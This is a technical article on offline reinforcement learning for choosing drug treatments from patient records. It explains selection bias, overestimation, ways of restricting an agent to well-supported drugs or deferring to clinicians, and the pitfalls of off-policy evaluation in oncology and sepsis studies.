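Patients who get experimental drugs may also have been healthier to begin with, since they get them largely through clinical trials, which tend to enrol young, fit people. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* describes a comparison of trial results for 22 cancer drugs, covering 29 uses, with the records of older Americans on Medicare. Survival was shorter in the Medicare patients for 28 of the 29 uses, with a median difference of 6.3 months. *Impact of clinical trial participation on survival* reports that, among 299 men with prostate cancer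 that no longer responded to hormone treatment, those who joined a trial lived a median of 23.5 months, compared with 11.0 months for the others. Some of that gap is probably immortal time again, because the study counted from when the cancer became resistant, and a man had to live long enough after that to join a trial.

*Identical chemotherapy schedules given on and off trial protocol* (Burgers, Arance and colleagues, 2002) found no such gap in survival between patients with small cell lung cancer treated inside a randomised trial and those treated outside it with the same standard regimen by the same team. The patients outside the trial had declined to take part or had not been eligible. Much of the advantage seen in other studies may therefore come from the hospital, the staff or how carefully they follow a protocol. If an agent's data omit these factors, its model will attribute their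 effect on survival to the drug.

Other biases make rare drugs look worse than they are, most obviously when doctors reserve them for the sickest patients. But with fifty rare drugs, bias will probably make some look better than they are, and the agent will tend to pick those.

Excluding rare drugs removes only some of the bias. The estimate for a common drug that doctors give late is also biased, and having data from a hundred patients makes it look precise. A list based on randomised trials protects better against bias than one based on how often drugs are used, because randomisation removes the link between a patient's fitness and the drug she gets.

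### How Q-learning passes the error back

In Q-learning, the target for each correction includes the highest estimate among the treatments available in the patient's next state:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The agent thus picks the highest of many noisy estimates at every decision, including the future decisions it evaluates while learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) cite an earlier result on how much this inflates the learning target. If m treatments are equally good, and the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε, the target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With errors of up to two months and γ = 0.99, the average excess is 1.6 months for 10 treatments and 1.9 months for the 107 in the ovarian cancer data.

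The inflated target then feeds into the estimate for the earlier month, where the agent again takes the maximum. If errors of the same size arise at each of ten successive decisions, the first estimate is nearly 19 months too high, ignoring deaths. Overestimating one rare drug can also distort choices among common ones. The agent may prefer one platinum regimen to another in month 3 because it expects that regimen to lead to a state where the rare drug's estimated benefit is inflated.

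Overestimation can change the ranking of treatments because, in practice, it inflates some estimates more than others. It tends to be worst where data are thin. van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that all had the same true value. They fitted a curve to each action's exact value at a few points, and the highest of the ten curves lay above the truth almost everywhere. More flexible curves that passed through every point did worse because they were less accurate between the points. Deep Q-networks are also highly flexible, and when the researchers trained them on Atari games, scores fell in some games as the overestimates grew sharply. The usual remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another, but this only partly removes the bias in deep networks, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

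An agent that can act in the world corrects some of these errors. If it overrates a drug, it tries the drug, sees the result and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that an offline agent never gets this correction. They use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that such an agent gives to actions missing from its data.

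Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another experiment, the offline agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, because it had no evidence against them, and it failed to learn the task.

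Doctors' records can produce the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* (Liu, Qiao and Altinel, 2021) gives the example of severe hyponatraemia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood. Doctors always treat it with concentrated saline, but some patients still do not improve. The records therefore contain some bad outcomes after saline and none after no treatment, because every patient was treated. An agent may conclude that it should leave the patient untreated.

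A learned simulator lies between these cases. Murphy and colleagues' agent could test aldesleukin in the simulator any number of times, so it could learn to predict the simulator's responses more accurately. But more practice could not correct errors in how the simulator modeled the drug.

### Harms that cost the agent nothing

An agent that earns a point for each month of life will choose a drug that gives 37 months over one that gives 36, even if the patient spends much of the 37 in hospital. This would be true even with perfect data, and it applies to the reward Murphy and colleagues used.

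The omission particularly affects rare drugs, because toxicity is one reason why drugs are rare. When doctors stop using a drug because patients can't tolerate it, the data include few patients who took it and don't record why doctors stopped. If the drug also has little effect on survival, the agent has only those few patients to learn from, and the drug's value could fall anywhere in a wide range. Restricting the agent to common drugs would indirectly restore some of the doctors' knowledge. But rarity is a poor measure of harm, since a drug can also be rare because it is new or expensive, and some of the most common cancer drugs are quite toxic.

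A more direct solution is to limit the harms explicitly. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, have their agent maximise its reward while keeping the expected total of each listed harm below a limit. Someone must then decide which harms to measure and where to set each limit, and the records must contain those harms. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, call reward design the fundamental bottleneck of clinical reinforcement learning.

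### When a shorter list helps

Write μ(a) for the true value of drug a, A for the full list and S for the allowed set. Every drug in S is also in A, so

max over S of μ(a) ≤ max over A of μ(a)

and a restriction can never help an agent that knows every true value. This holds only if μ measures what matters to patients. If it leaves out toxicity, the agent with the full list will get the higher score but may do more harm.

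An agent with estimated values falls short of the best drug on its list. Its average shortfall is the selection error, L:

L(A) = max over A of μ(a) − average true value of the drug it picks from A

The average result is therefore the best true value on the list minus the selection error. Comparing the two lists shows that the restriction raises survival exactly when

L(A) − L(S) > max over A of μ(a) − max over S of μ(a)

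The left side is the selection error that the restriction removes, and the right side is the benefit of the best excluded drug. The table applies this to the ten standard and fifty rare drugs, with the same numbers of patients as before. All drugs not singled out in the table have a true mean of 36 months.

| True mean survival | Average result, ten standard drugs | Average result, all sixty drugs |
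|---|---|---|
| All drugs 36 months | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| One rare drug 46 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| One standard drug 46 | 45.9 | 36.0 |
| One standard drug 46, one rare drug 56 | 45.9 | 39.3 |

When the only good drug is rare, patients do slightly worse under the restriction. They lose much less than the ten months the drug would add, because the unrestricted agent hardly ever finds it. When the good drug is a standard one, the restriction gains patients almost ten months. A hundred patients are plenty to distinguish that drug from the other nine, but the unrestricted agent picks rare drugs with estimates in the seventies instead.

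In the last case, the best drug is rare and so is excluded, but the restriction still gains more than six months because it removes 16.6 months of selection error while giving up 10 months of possible benefit.

These results depend heavily on the amount of data, and also on the number of rare drugs. In the last case, the unrestricted agent would match the restricted one with about seven patients per rare drug, and outperform it with more. With five rare drugs instead of fifty, still with two patients each, the unrestricted agent would be about a month ahead.

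The case for the restriction is stronger when the agent chooses a sequence of treatments, because each added choice multiplies the number of possible sequences while the number of patients stays the same. Three successive choices among 107 treatments allow about 1.2 million sequences, while three choices among ten allow 1,000.

The example also assumes that rare drugs are as good on average as standard ones. If they are worse, perhaps because doctors had good reasons to stop using them, the unrestricted agent's patients do worse by that difference, even when no drug stands out. If rare drugs had a true mean of 30 months, the highest estimate among them would still be about 68 months, so the agent would pick a rare drug and patients would live six months less than on any standard drug.

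Theory gives a restricted agent limited guarantees. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an agent confined to the choices in its data will do at least as well as whoever made those choices, if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Patients don't meet that condition, because two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same drug. Yan and colleagues allowed for chance and proved that their agent comes close to the best policy the data support. Neither result bounds the benefit of a drug that the data don't cover.

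### Shrinkage and pessimism as alternatives to a list

With a threshold of 5 patients, a fixed list excludes a drug given to 4 patients but treats the data on a drug given to 5 as fully reliable. Statistical corrections can instead gradually reduce the agent's confidence in a drug's estimated benefit as the data get thinner.

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average for all drugs, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. If true values vary between drugs with a standard deviation of τ, the share of an estimate's distance from the average that should remain is

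τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose τ is 5 months. Shrinkage then keeps 81% of the distance between a standard drug's raw estimate and the average, but only 8% for a rare drug, so a rare drug with a raw estimate of 74 months ends up at 39. Choosing the highest raw estimate among all sixty drugs gives patients 39.2 months on average. Choosing the highest shrunken estimate gives 43.0, and choosing from the fixed list of ten standard drugs gives 42.9, so the list captures nearly all the benefit of shrinkage.

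The list does worse when drugs differ more. With τ at 15 months, which would be extraordinary for cancer drugs, the list and the raw estimates both give about 59 months, and shrinkage gives about 62. Some rare drugs are then so good that even results from two patients are useful evidence, but the list excludes those drugs.

Shrinkage depends on having a sensible average to shrink towards. If rare drugs are generally worse, pulling their estimates towards the average for all drugs makes them look better than they are. Bastani and colleagues show that an agent can exploit such errors, because a model that pulls its poorly supported estimates towards zero introduces its own bias. The designer can give rare drugs a lower average or vary the strength of the pull, as *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does for online experiments. Both approaches rely on assumptions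 that are hard to test with only a handful of patients per drug.

A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. In the original example, subtracting two standard errors, which gives roughly the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, leaves the best-looking rare drug at 40 months and the best-looking standard drug at 35, so the agent still picks the rare drug. Subtracting three leaves them at 23 and 32, and the agent picks the standard drug. Two standard errors are a reasonable penalty for one drug chosen in advance, but the penalty has to be larger when the agent picks the best-looking of fifty, because luck has probably inflated that drug's estimate.

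An agent penalized too heavily for unusual choices may also settle on the most common treatment even when it is a bad one. Restricting the agent to frequently used drugs has the same weakness. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) notes that poor treatment choices can outnumber good ones in medical records, for reasons that include patients' preferences and shortages of time and resources. Conversely, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent trained with a standard penalty can still give high values to weakly supported treatments.

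Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied how closely an agent had to stick to recorded actions in nine simulated movement tasks. Its average score was 62.6 under a very strong constraint and 66.6 over a range of fairly strong ones, then fell to 41.9 and 19.3 as the researchers loosened the constraint further. Too much caution lowered the score by only a few points, far less than too little did. Results from simulated movement shouldn't be used to set a threshold for drugs, but they match the pattern in the drug example, where wrongly excluding a good rare drug loses 0.7 months and wrongly admitting fifty mediocre ones loses almost ten.

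Shrinkage and pessimism let the agent choose a rare drug once enough evidence for it builds up, without anyone having to revise a list. But they deal only with noise. An estimate inflated by immortal time can have a small standard error, and neither method will correct it or supply a missing measure of toxicity. A guideline panel can take account of randomised trials and side effects that the agent's data omit. An agent can also shrink its estimates and still choose only from a guideline's list, which removes most of the remaining selection error among drugs that a panel has already judged acceptable.

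## Ways to restrict an agent's choices

A designer can remove drugs from the agent's list, lower the estimated value of drugs with little supporting evidence, keep the agent's choices close to those of clinicians, or have the agent leave some decisions to clinicians. These methods can lead to different drug choices for the same patient, even when applied to the same records.

### One patient and four drugs

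Suppose the records hold 190 treatment decisions for patients in a given state. Clinicians chose drug A 120 times, B 60 times, C 8 times and D twice. The agent estimates survival at 40 months with A, 41 with B, 47 with C and 70 with D. A guideline recommends A and C for these patients.

| Method | Setting | Drug given |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | None | D |
| Count-threshold mask | At least 10 uses | B |
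| Guideline filter | A and C allowed | C |
| Top-k rule | Only the commonest drug | A |
| Penalty on drugs with under 10 uses | 10 months | D |
| Penalty on drugs with under 10 uses | 30 months | B |
| Conservative Q-learning | Weight of 1.5 | B |
| Clinicians' shares kept for rare drugs (SPIBB) | Under 10 uses counts as rare | B for 94.7% of patients, C for 4.2%, D for 1.1% |
| Violation budget | Rare drugs in at most 5% of decisions | B for 95%, D for 5% |
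| Deferral | When the best-looking drug has under 10 uses | Whatever the clinician chooses |

The mask excludes C because it has too few uses, while the guideline filter excludes B because it is not in the guideline. Requiring both would leave the agent only A.

The data cannot show which of them is right. With the same spread in survival as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 2 months for A, 3 for B, 8 for C and 17 for D. C's 6-month lead over B could easily be due to chance.

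### Taking drugs off the list

A count-threshold mask removes every drug with too few recorded uses:

allowed set in state s = { a : N(s,a) ≥ n }

N(s,a) is the number of times clinicians gave drug a to patients in state s, and n is the count threshold. The agent picks the drug in the allowed set with the highest estimate.

The threshold n can determine the treatment. For this patient, an n between 3 and 8 gives C, between 9 and 60 gives B, and between 61 and 120 gives A. Above 120 no drug is left, so the designer also needs a fallback. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that the right threshold is often unclear and that some rare treatments may be crucial to a better policy. When they deleted from a set of sepsis records every combination of state and treatment used fewer than 100 times, an ordinary agent's estimated survival score fell far below the clinicians'.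 Deleting records is cruder than masking choices because it also discards information about how those patients' illness developed.

The count also depends on how the designer groups similar measurements into states, since no two patients have identical measurements. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They sorted the children's hourly measurements into clusters and counted how often clinicians made each adjustment within a cluster. Larger clusters contain more recorded uses of each treatment, but they pool patients who may need different care.

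Some agents use a minimum share of clinicians' choices instead of a minimum count. In a large dataset, a share rule might exclude a drug even though the data on it are ample. For example, a drug chosen in 1% of 100,000 decisions has 1,000 uses.

A guideline filter replaces the count with a set of written conditions. For mechanical ventilation, den Hengst (2023), in *Learning to Behave*, expresses the guideline as clauses φ₁ to φₘ, and the filter allows a treatment if it satisfies at least one of them:

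a is allowed in state s if (s,a) satisfies φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₘ

Each clause sets ranges for the patient's measurements and the treatment, all of which must be met. For ovarian cancer, a clause might require at least six months since the last platinum treatment and allow carboplatin. The filter can check this only if the patient's state includes the time since the last platinum treatment.

Guidelines also set goals for the patient's condition. A filter cannot enforce these, because a patient may arrive far outside the target range and take days to reach it. den Hengst instead adds a reward for moving towards the goals:

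new reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) rises with the share of goals the patient's state meets. Rewards of this form can guide learning without changing which policy is best. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) report that the extra reward had no positive effect.

When a guideline filter fails, it is typically because it ignores how much data the agent has on the drugs it allows. In the four-drug case, the agent chooses C, which has 8 uses, over A, which has 120. The guideline panel may have good evidence that C is acceptable, but the agent prefers it to A because of a noisy estimate.

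The top-k rule allows the k treatments that clinicians choose most often in the patient's state. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, give each of them a share in proportion to its use:

π(a|s) = p(a|s) / (sum of p over the top k), if a is in the top k; otherwise 0

Here p(a|s) is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose drug a. With k = 2, two thirds of patients get A and one third get B. Matsson and colleagues intend the clinician to choose among the k drugs, using these shares as a guide. Another version of the rule picks whichever of the k drugs has the best average outcome among similar patients. It picks B with k = 2, C with k = 3 and D with k = 4.

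Because k is fixed, the rule does not adjust for the amount of data in each state. In a state with only five records, the third most common drug may have been used only once. The rule can also be too conservative in chronic disease, where the most common choice is to keep patients on their current drug. Matsson and colleagues handle this with two decision trees, one to predict whether a patient will switch drugs and another to predict the new drug.

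### Lowering the estimates of rare drugs

A designer can leave every drug on the list but charge the agent for using rare ones:

new reward = r(s,a) − λ, if N(s,a) < n

Satija and colleagues gave the agent a penalty of 10 points each time it used a treatment with fewer than 10 recorded uses in the patient's state. The main reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death. They kept the penalty as a separate score so that a user could decide how much weight to give it.

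The penalty must exceed the rare drug's apparent advantage, which the designer doesn't know in advance. D leads B by 29 months, so a penalty of 10 doesn't change the agent's choice and a penalty of 30 is only just enough. C receives the same penalty as D even though it has been used four times as often. The penalty also applies every time the agent gives the drug, so 5 points a month adds up to 30 over a six-month course but only 5 if the patient takes the drug once.

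A finite penalty, however large, does not guarantee compliance. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess-playing agents, notes that a penalty becomes equivalent to a hard mask only as it grows without limit. Den Hengst compared the two in a staffing problem at a bank, where some dismissals were forbidden. On one of two goals, the penalised agent broke the rule in 0.34% of its decisions, while the masked agent never did. However, the penalised agent scored higher on that goal, 0.87 against 0.74.

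Conservative Q-learning lowers estimates in proportion to how far the agent departs from clinicians. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the error that the agent minimises during training. In one common version, the total is

α [ log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Σ π_b(a|s) Q(s,a) ] + ½ (prediction error)²

where both sums run over all treatments and π_b(a|s) is the share of clinicians who gave treatment a in state s. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate when one treatment stands out, so minimising it pushes that estimate down. The next term pushes up the estimates of treatments that clinicians often gave. The weight α sets the strength of both.

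For a single decision, the result is

Q(s,a) = raw estimate − α [ p(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1 ]

where p(a|s) is the share of patients who would get the drug if the agent chose at random, with odds that rise steeply with the estimate. A drug loses value if the agent favours it more than clinicians do, and gains value if the agent favours it less.

In the four-drug case, a weight of 1 brings the estimates to 40.7 months for A, 41.2 for B, 41.3 for C and 41.4 for D, so the agent still picks D, which leads by 0.1 months. It picks B at a weight of 1.5 and A at a weight of 3. As the weight grows, the agent moves towards the clinicians' most common choice.

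Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough weight makes the estimated value of the agent's policy very unlikely to exceed its true value. The required weight shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee covers the policy as a whole, so the estimate for an individual treatment can still be too high, particularly if clinicians use that treatment often.

Like other cautious methods, conservative Q-learning performs worse when the recorded choices are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows its performance falling on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random actions in the data grew. Yan and colleagues object that conservative Q-learning discourages unfamiliar treatments but not unfamiliar patient states. A series of individually common treatments can still leave a patient in a condition that few patients in the records had.

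### Keeping the clinicians' shares

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, falls back on the clinicians' behaviour wherever data are thin. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set the probability of every rarely tried action to its share in the existing policy:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s), if N(s,a) < n

All the remaining probability goes to the well-supported action with the highest estimate. With a threshold of 10, C keeps its probability of 8/190 and D keeps 2/190. B gets the other 180/190, or 94.7%, which includes the share clinicians gave to A.

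Unlike a mask, SPIBB keeps prescribing rare drugs, but at random. Clinicians may have given D to two patients because of a rare mutation that the records don't mention. SPIBB would give D to 1.1% of patients in this state whether or not they had the mutation.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce a rare action's share but not increase it, so the agent can drop rare drugs that look harmful. It would change nothing here, because C and D both look better than B. The variant has no formal safety guarantee, although it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

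The original does have a guarantee. If the threshold is high enough, the new policy is very unlikely to do worse than the clinicians by more than a chosen margin ζ. *More for Less* (2023) gives the threshold needed:

n = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

V is the largest possible value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and treatments, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Satija and colleagues' sepsis data have 750 states, 25 treatments, rewards of up to 100 points and γ = 0.99. With these values, the formula requires about 17 billion uses of each treatment in each state to give 95% confidence of losing no more than 10 points, equivalent to about 5 percentage points of survival. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. Thresholds this low may still be useful, but the theorem does not show that they are safe.

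*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the cut-off with a limit on the total departure from the clinicians' shares:

Σ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is the likely error in the estimate for treatment a from the data, so changing the share of a poorly understood drug uses up more of the limit. This doesn't always protect against a badly inflated estimate. Suppose the error is one divided by the square root of the number of uses, and ε is 0.1. By its own estimates, the agent then does best by moving 12.5% of patients from A to D, which raises D's share from 1.1% to 13.6%. It does this even though changing D's share uses up the most of the limit per patient, because D's apparent benefit is so large.

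### Setting a budget for violations

A constrained objective allows some violations but limits their expected total:

maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ c̄

V_r is the expected reward, V_c is the expected number or severity of violations, and c̄ is the budget. A violation can be a dangerous measurement, such as very low blood pressure, or the use of a rare drug. Yan and colleagues limit physiological harms and also set a budget for combinations of patient state and treatment that fall outside the data.

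Because the budget applies to the average, the agent can use all of it on the drug with the most inflated estimate. When rare drugs are limited to 5% of decisions, the agent gives D to 5% of patients, nearly five times the clinicians' rate, and never gives C.

Sparse data also affect the agent's estimates of violations. If few patients took a drug and none happened to have a serious reaction, the drug may seem to use none of the budget.

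Satija and colleagues avoid setting limits in advance by requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the clinicians on each score separately. Clinicians gave C or D in 5.3% of the decisions here, so the limit on rare drugs for this state would be 5.3%.

### Leaving the decision to a clinician

Deferral gives the agent the extra option of making no recommendation. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, have the agent defer when

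P( V_agent < V_clinician − c ) > τ

V_agent is the patient's expected outcome if the agent decides now, and V_clinician is the expected outcome if the clinician does. Both account for the option to defer again later. The penalty c represents the burden on the clinician, and τ is the highest acceptable probability that the agent's choice is worse. Joshi and colleagues point out that deferring too late can cause irreversible harm and deferring too early adds to clinicians' work.

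An inflated estimate can make the agent too confident to defer. If the agent uses D's estimate of 70 months without adjustment, with a standard error of 17 months, the probability that D is worse than the clinicians' usual mix of drugs is only about 4%, ignoring the cost of deferring. With τ at 10%, the agent would prescribe D. If the agent is built on the assumption that true survival differs between drugs by only about 5 months around an average of 40, the probability rises to nearly 40% and the agent defers. Joshi and colleagues' method starts from prior assumptions of this kind, but the designer still has to choose them well.

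Other systems defer for different reasons. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) describes an agent that decides each day whether to give breathless patients a drug that removes excess fluid. It defers in the 36 of its 60 states where the choice makes little difference to survival. This avoids needless disagreement with clinicians, but it doesn't protect against the agent's errors in the remaining states, where the choice matters most.

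*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), on antibiotics, makes deferral an action with its own reward:

r(defer) = r(doctor's choice) + λ

A higher λ makes the agent defer more often. It learns to step in mainly when doctors are likely to choose badly, which also reduces the number of alerts they have to read.

### Filtering during learning or only at the end

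A designer can train an unrestricted agent and apply the allowed set only when it recommends a treatment. den Hengst writes this output filter as

π_C(a|s) = π(a|s) / (sum of π over the allowed treatments), if a is allowed; otherwise 0

The filter works with any trained policy, but the formula fails if the agent assigns zero probability to every allowed treatment. That happens in the four-drug case, because the unrestricted agent always chooses D. The designer then needs a fallback, such as choosing the allowed drug with the highest estimate.

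A more serious problem is that the agent's estimates still assume it can use the forbidden drugs later. Suppose that a month earlier the agent had to choose between two common drugs, X and Y. X leads to the state with drugs A to D, and Y leads to a state where a common drug has an accurate estimate of 50 months. With a reward of 1 for the month and γ = 0.99, the unrestricted agent learns these values:

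X: 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3

Y: 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5

The agent chooses X, and the output filter allows it. A month later, a mask with a 10-use threshold blocks D, so the patient gets B. If B's estimate is accurate, X was worth only 1 + 0.99 × 41 = 41.6 months, and the patient has lost about 9 months even though every drug she received was on the allowed list.

A learning-time filter removes this error by taking the maximum over allowed treatments only:

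Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over allowed a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate. The filter also sets the value of every forbidden treatment to minus infinity, so the agent cannot choose it. The agent now values X at 41.6 and chooses Y. The filter does not correct overestimated values of allowed drugs, and the data must contain at least one allowed treatment for every state.

den Hengst and colleagues applied their ventilation guideline in both places. One version filters the finished policy, and another builds the filter into the Q-learning update. The output version also works for an agent that imitates clinicians, which has no Q-values to correct.

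SPIBB can also operate at both points. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues calculate the value of the next state as

V(s′) = Σ π_b(a|s′) Q(s′,a) over unsupported treatments + (clinicians' total share for supported treatments) × (highest Q among them)

and use the same shares when the agent acts. For the four-drug state this gives 41.6 months. If D's true value is 40, its inflated estimate adds only 0.3 months to that figure, whereas an unrestricted agent would value the state at 70.

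An agent trained with a penalty for breaking rules may still need a hard filter afterwards. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent with a penalty for each breach of four guideline-based rules. Its violation rate was still 22.88%. An output filter cut this to 0.41% but changed about a fifth of the agent's decisions. The agent had therefore learned its values for a policy noticeably different from the filtered one.

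### Who sets the threshold and updates the list

Researchers often choose the threshold by trying several. Laroche and colleagues tune it to be high enough for safety but low enough to allow improvement. In Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues' ECMO study, physicians chose the target ranges for the children's measurements and decided how large a change counted as a treatment decision. The researchers then compared different support thresholds. Joshi and colleagues argue that experts who understand the risks should set the penalty for deferring, and that it should be lower in intensive care than in chronic disease so that the agent defers more readily.

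Choosing the threshold that gives the highest estimated survival can defeat the threshold's purpose, because a looser threshold allows more inflated estimates. Clinicians can help by setting a minimum amount of evidence before anyone sees the agent's results.

Once the agent is in use, a frequency list changes as new records arrive. But if clinicians follow the agent's advice, an excluded drug will gain few new uses and may stay excluded permanently. SPIBB avoids this by continuing to prescribe rare drugs at the clinicians' rates, so C would reach 10 uses after about 50 more patients in this state, and D after about 760. Laroche and colleagues suggest that trying rare actions may be worthwhile when an agent learns from successive batches of data. But assigning rare drugs to patients at random to gather data would be an experiment and would need the consent and oversight of a clinical trial.

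A guideline list changes when the panel revises its recommendations and someone translates them into new rules. An output filter can apply the new rules immediately, whereas a learning-time filter requires the designer to retrain the agent. If a regulator withdraws drug B, an output filter can stop the agent from recommending it the same day, but the agent will overvalue earlier treatments that lead to B until it is retrained.

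Adding a drug to the list of permitted drugs is harder than removing one, because the agent also needs an estimate of the new drug's effect. If the records contain no patients who took it, the designer has to bring in trial results or leave decisions about that drug to the clinician.

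## Evidence from hospital and registry records

Several research groups have trained restricted and unrestricted agents on the records of real patients, mostly people with sepsis. They report what the agents advise, such as how often they recommend a rare treatment or break a guideline rule, which researchers can count directly by running the agents on recorded patients. They also estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the advice, because nobody observed those outcomes.

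In most of these studies, restrictions changed the advice in the intended direction. Their effect on survival is much harder to establish, and some of the published estimates are not believable.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Importance weighting is the general form of the method described earlier, in which patients whose treatment matches the new policy stand in for the others. Each patient's weight is

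w = product over all decisions of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where a is the treatment recorded in state s, π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' behaviour policy. Suppose a patient received three treatments in turn, which doctors give to 50%, 20% and 10% of patients in her state at the time. If the new policy would certainly have given the same three, her weight is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, and she stands in for 100 patients. If the policy would never have given one of them, her weight is zero.

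The usual estimate is a weighted average of the outcomes G:

estimated value = Σ wG / Σ w

This version, called weighted importance sampling, has some bias, which fades as the number of patients grows.

The weights are often very uneven, so a large dataset can behave like a tiny one. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If ten patients have a weight of 10 each and everyone else has zero, the effective sample size is 10. If one of the ten instead has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the total is still 100, but the effective sample size falls to 1.2 and the estimate is essentially one patient's outcome.

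Nobody knows the true probability that doctors would choose each treatment, so researchers must estimate that as well. Matsson and colleagues used decision trees for this, and Nambiar and colleagues used a form of logistic regression. If the estimate for a treatment is 1% but doctors give it 2% of the time, every patient who received it counts twice as much as they should, and such errors multiply over successive decisions.

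Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights. It learns the value of following a given policy from the records, using the Q-learning update with the policy's own choice in place of the highest estimate:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

Estimating a policy's performance with a model uses every patient's record, and the results look much steadier than those from weighting patients. But where doctors rarely did what the policy recommends, the model extrapolates, and readers can't tell from the final figure how much it did so. Doubly robust methods start from a model's estimate and use weighted patients to correct its errors.

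### A random policy with the highest score

Matsson and colleagues compared policies for treating arthritis and sepsis, and reported effective sample sizes for every policy. The arthritis data came from a registry of 1,565 patients starting their first biologic or similar targeted drug, and the policies chose among eight drug classes. The score was 10 minus a disease activity index, where an index of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The sepsis data covered 11,482 patients for up to 24 hours, with 25 dose combinations and a score of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers repeated all analyses on 50 random splits of the data.

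| Policy | Arthritis: score | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: score | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, in proportion to use | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best-looking of the two most common | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 16 |
| Best-looking of the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
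| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3 | 86.0 | 14 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 6 | 67.3 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing doses at random scored higher than every other policy in sepsis, and random treatment came second in arthritis. The sepsis ranking is worthless as a guide to treatment because it places random doses of fluid and vasopressor above the doses chosen by intensive-care doctors. The sample sizes explain this ranking.

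A random policy gives each of the 25 sepsis treatments a probability of 4%. If a patient's doctors chose a treatment with a 50% probability at each of six decisions, her weight is (0.04/0.5)⁶, or less than one in three million. If another patient's doctors chose a treatment with a 2% probability each time, his weight is (0.04/0.02)⁶ = 64, as much as 240 million patients like her. The score therefore reflects the one or two most unusually treated people in the test data. About 86% of the sepsis patients survived, so these people usually did too, and the score is then near 100.

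The random policy's score of 97.9 is probably a median, although the paper describes its scores as averages. A quarter of that policy's scores were 59.7 or lower and none could exceed 100, so their mean could not be above about 90.

The same calculation shows that the learned agents' high scores are unreliable. With 86% survival, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of about 70 points, so the standard error is roughly 70 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For Q-learning in sepsis, the standard error is about 19 points, which is larger than its 14-point lead over the clinicians.

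Always giving the most common treatment is the tightest possible frequency restriction, and its scores have far better support. In arthritis, it would lower average disease activity from 11.1 to 9.3, and its range of scores across the splits was well separated from the clinicians' range. In sepsis, it scored only 2.5 points better than the clinicians, with a standard error of about 9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

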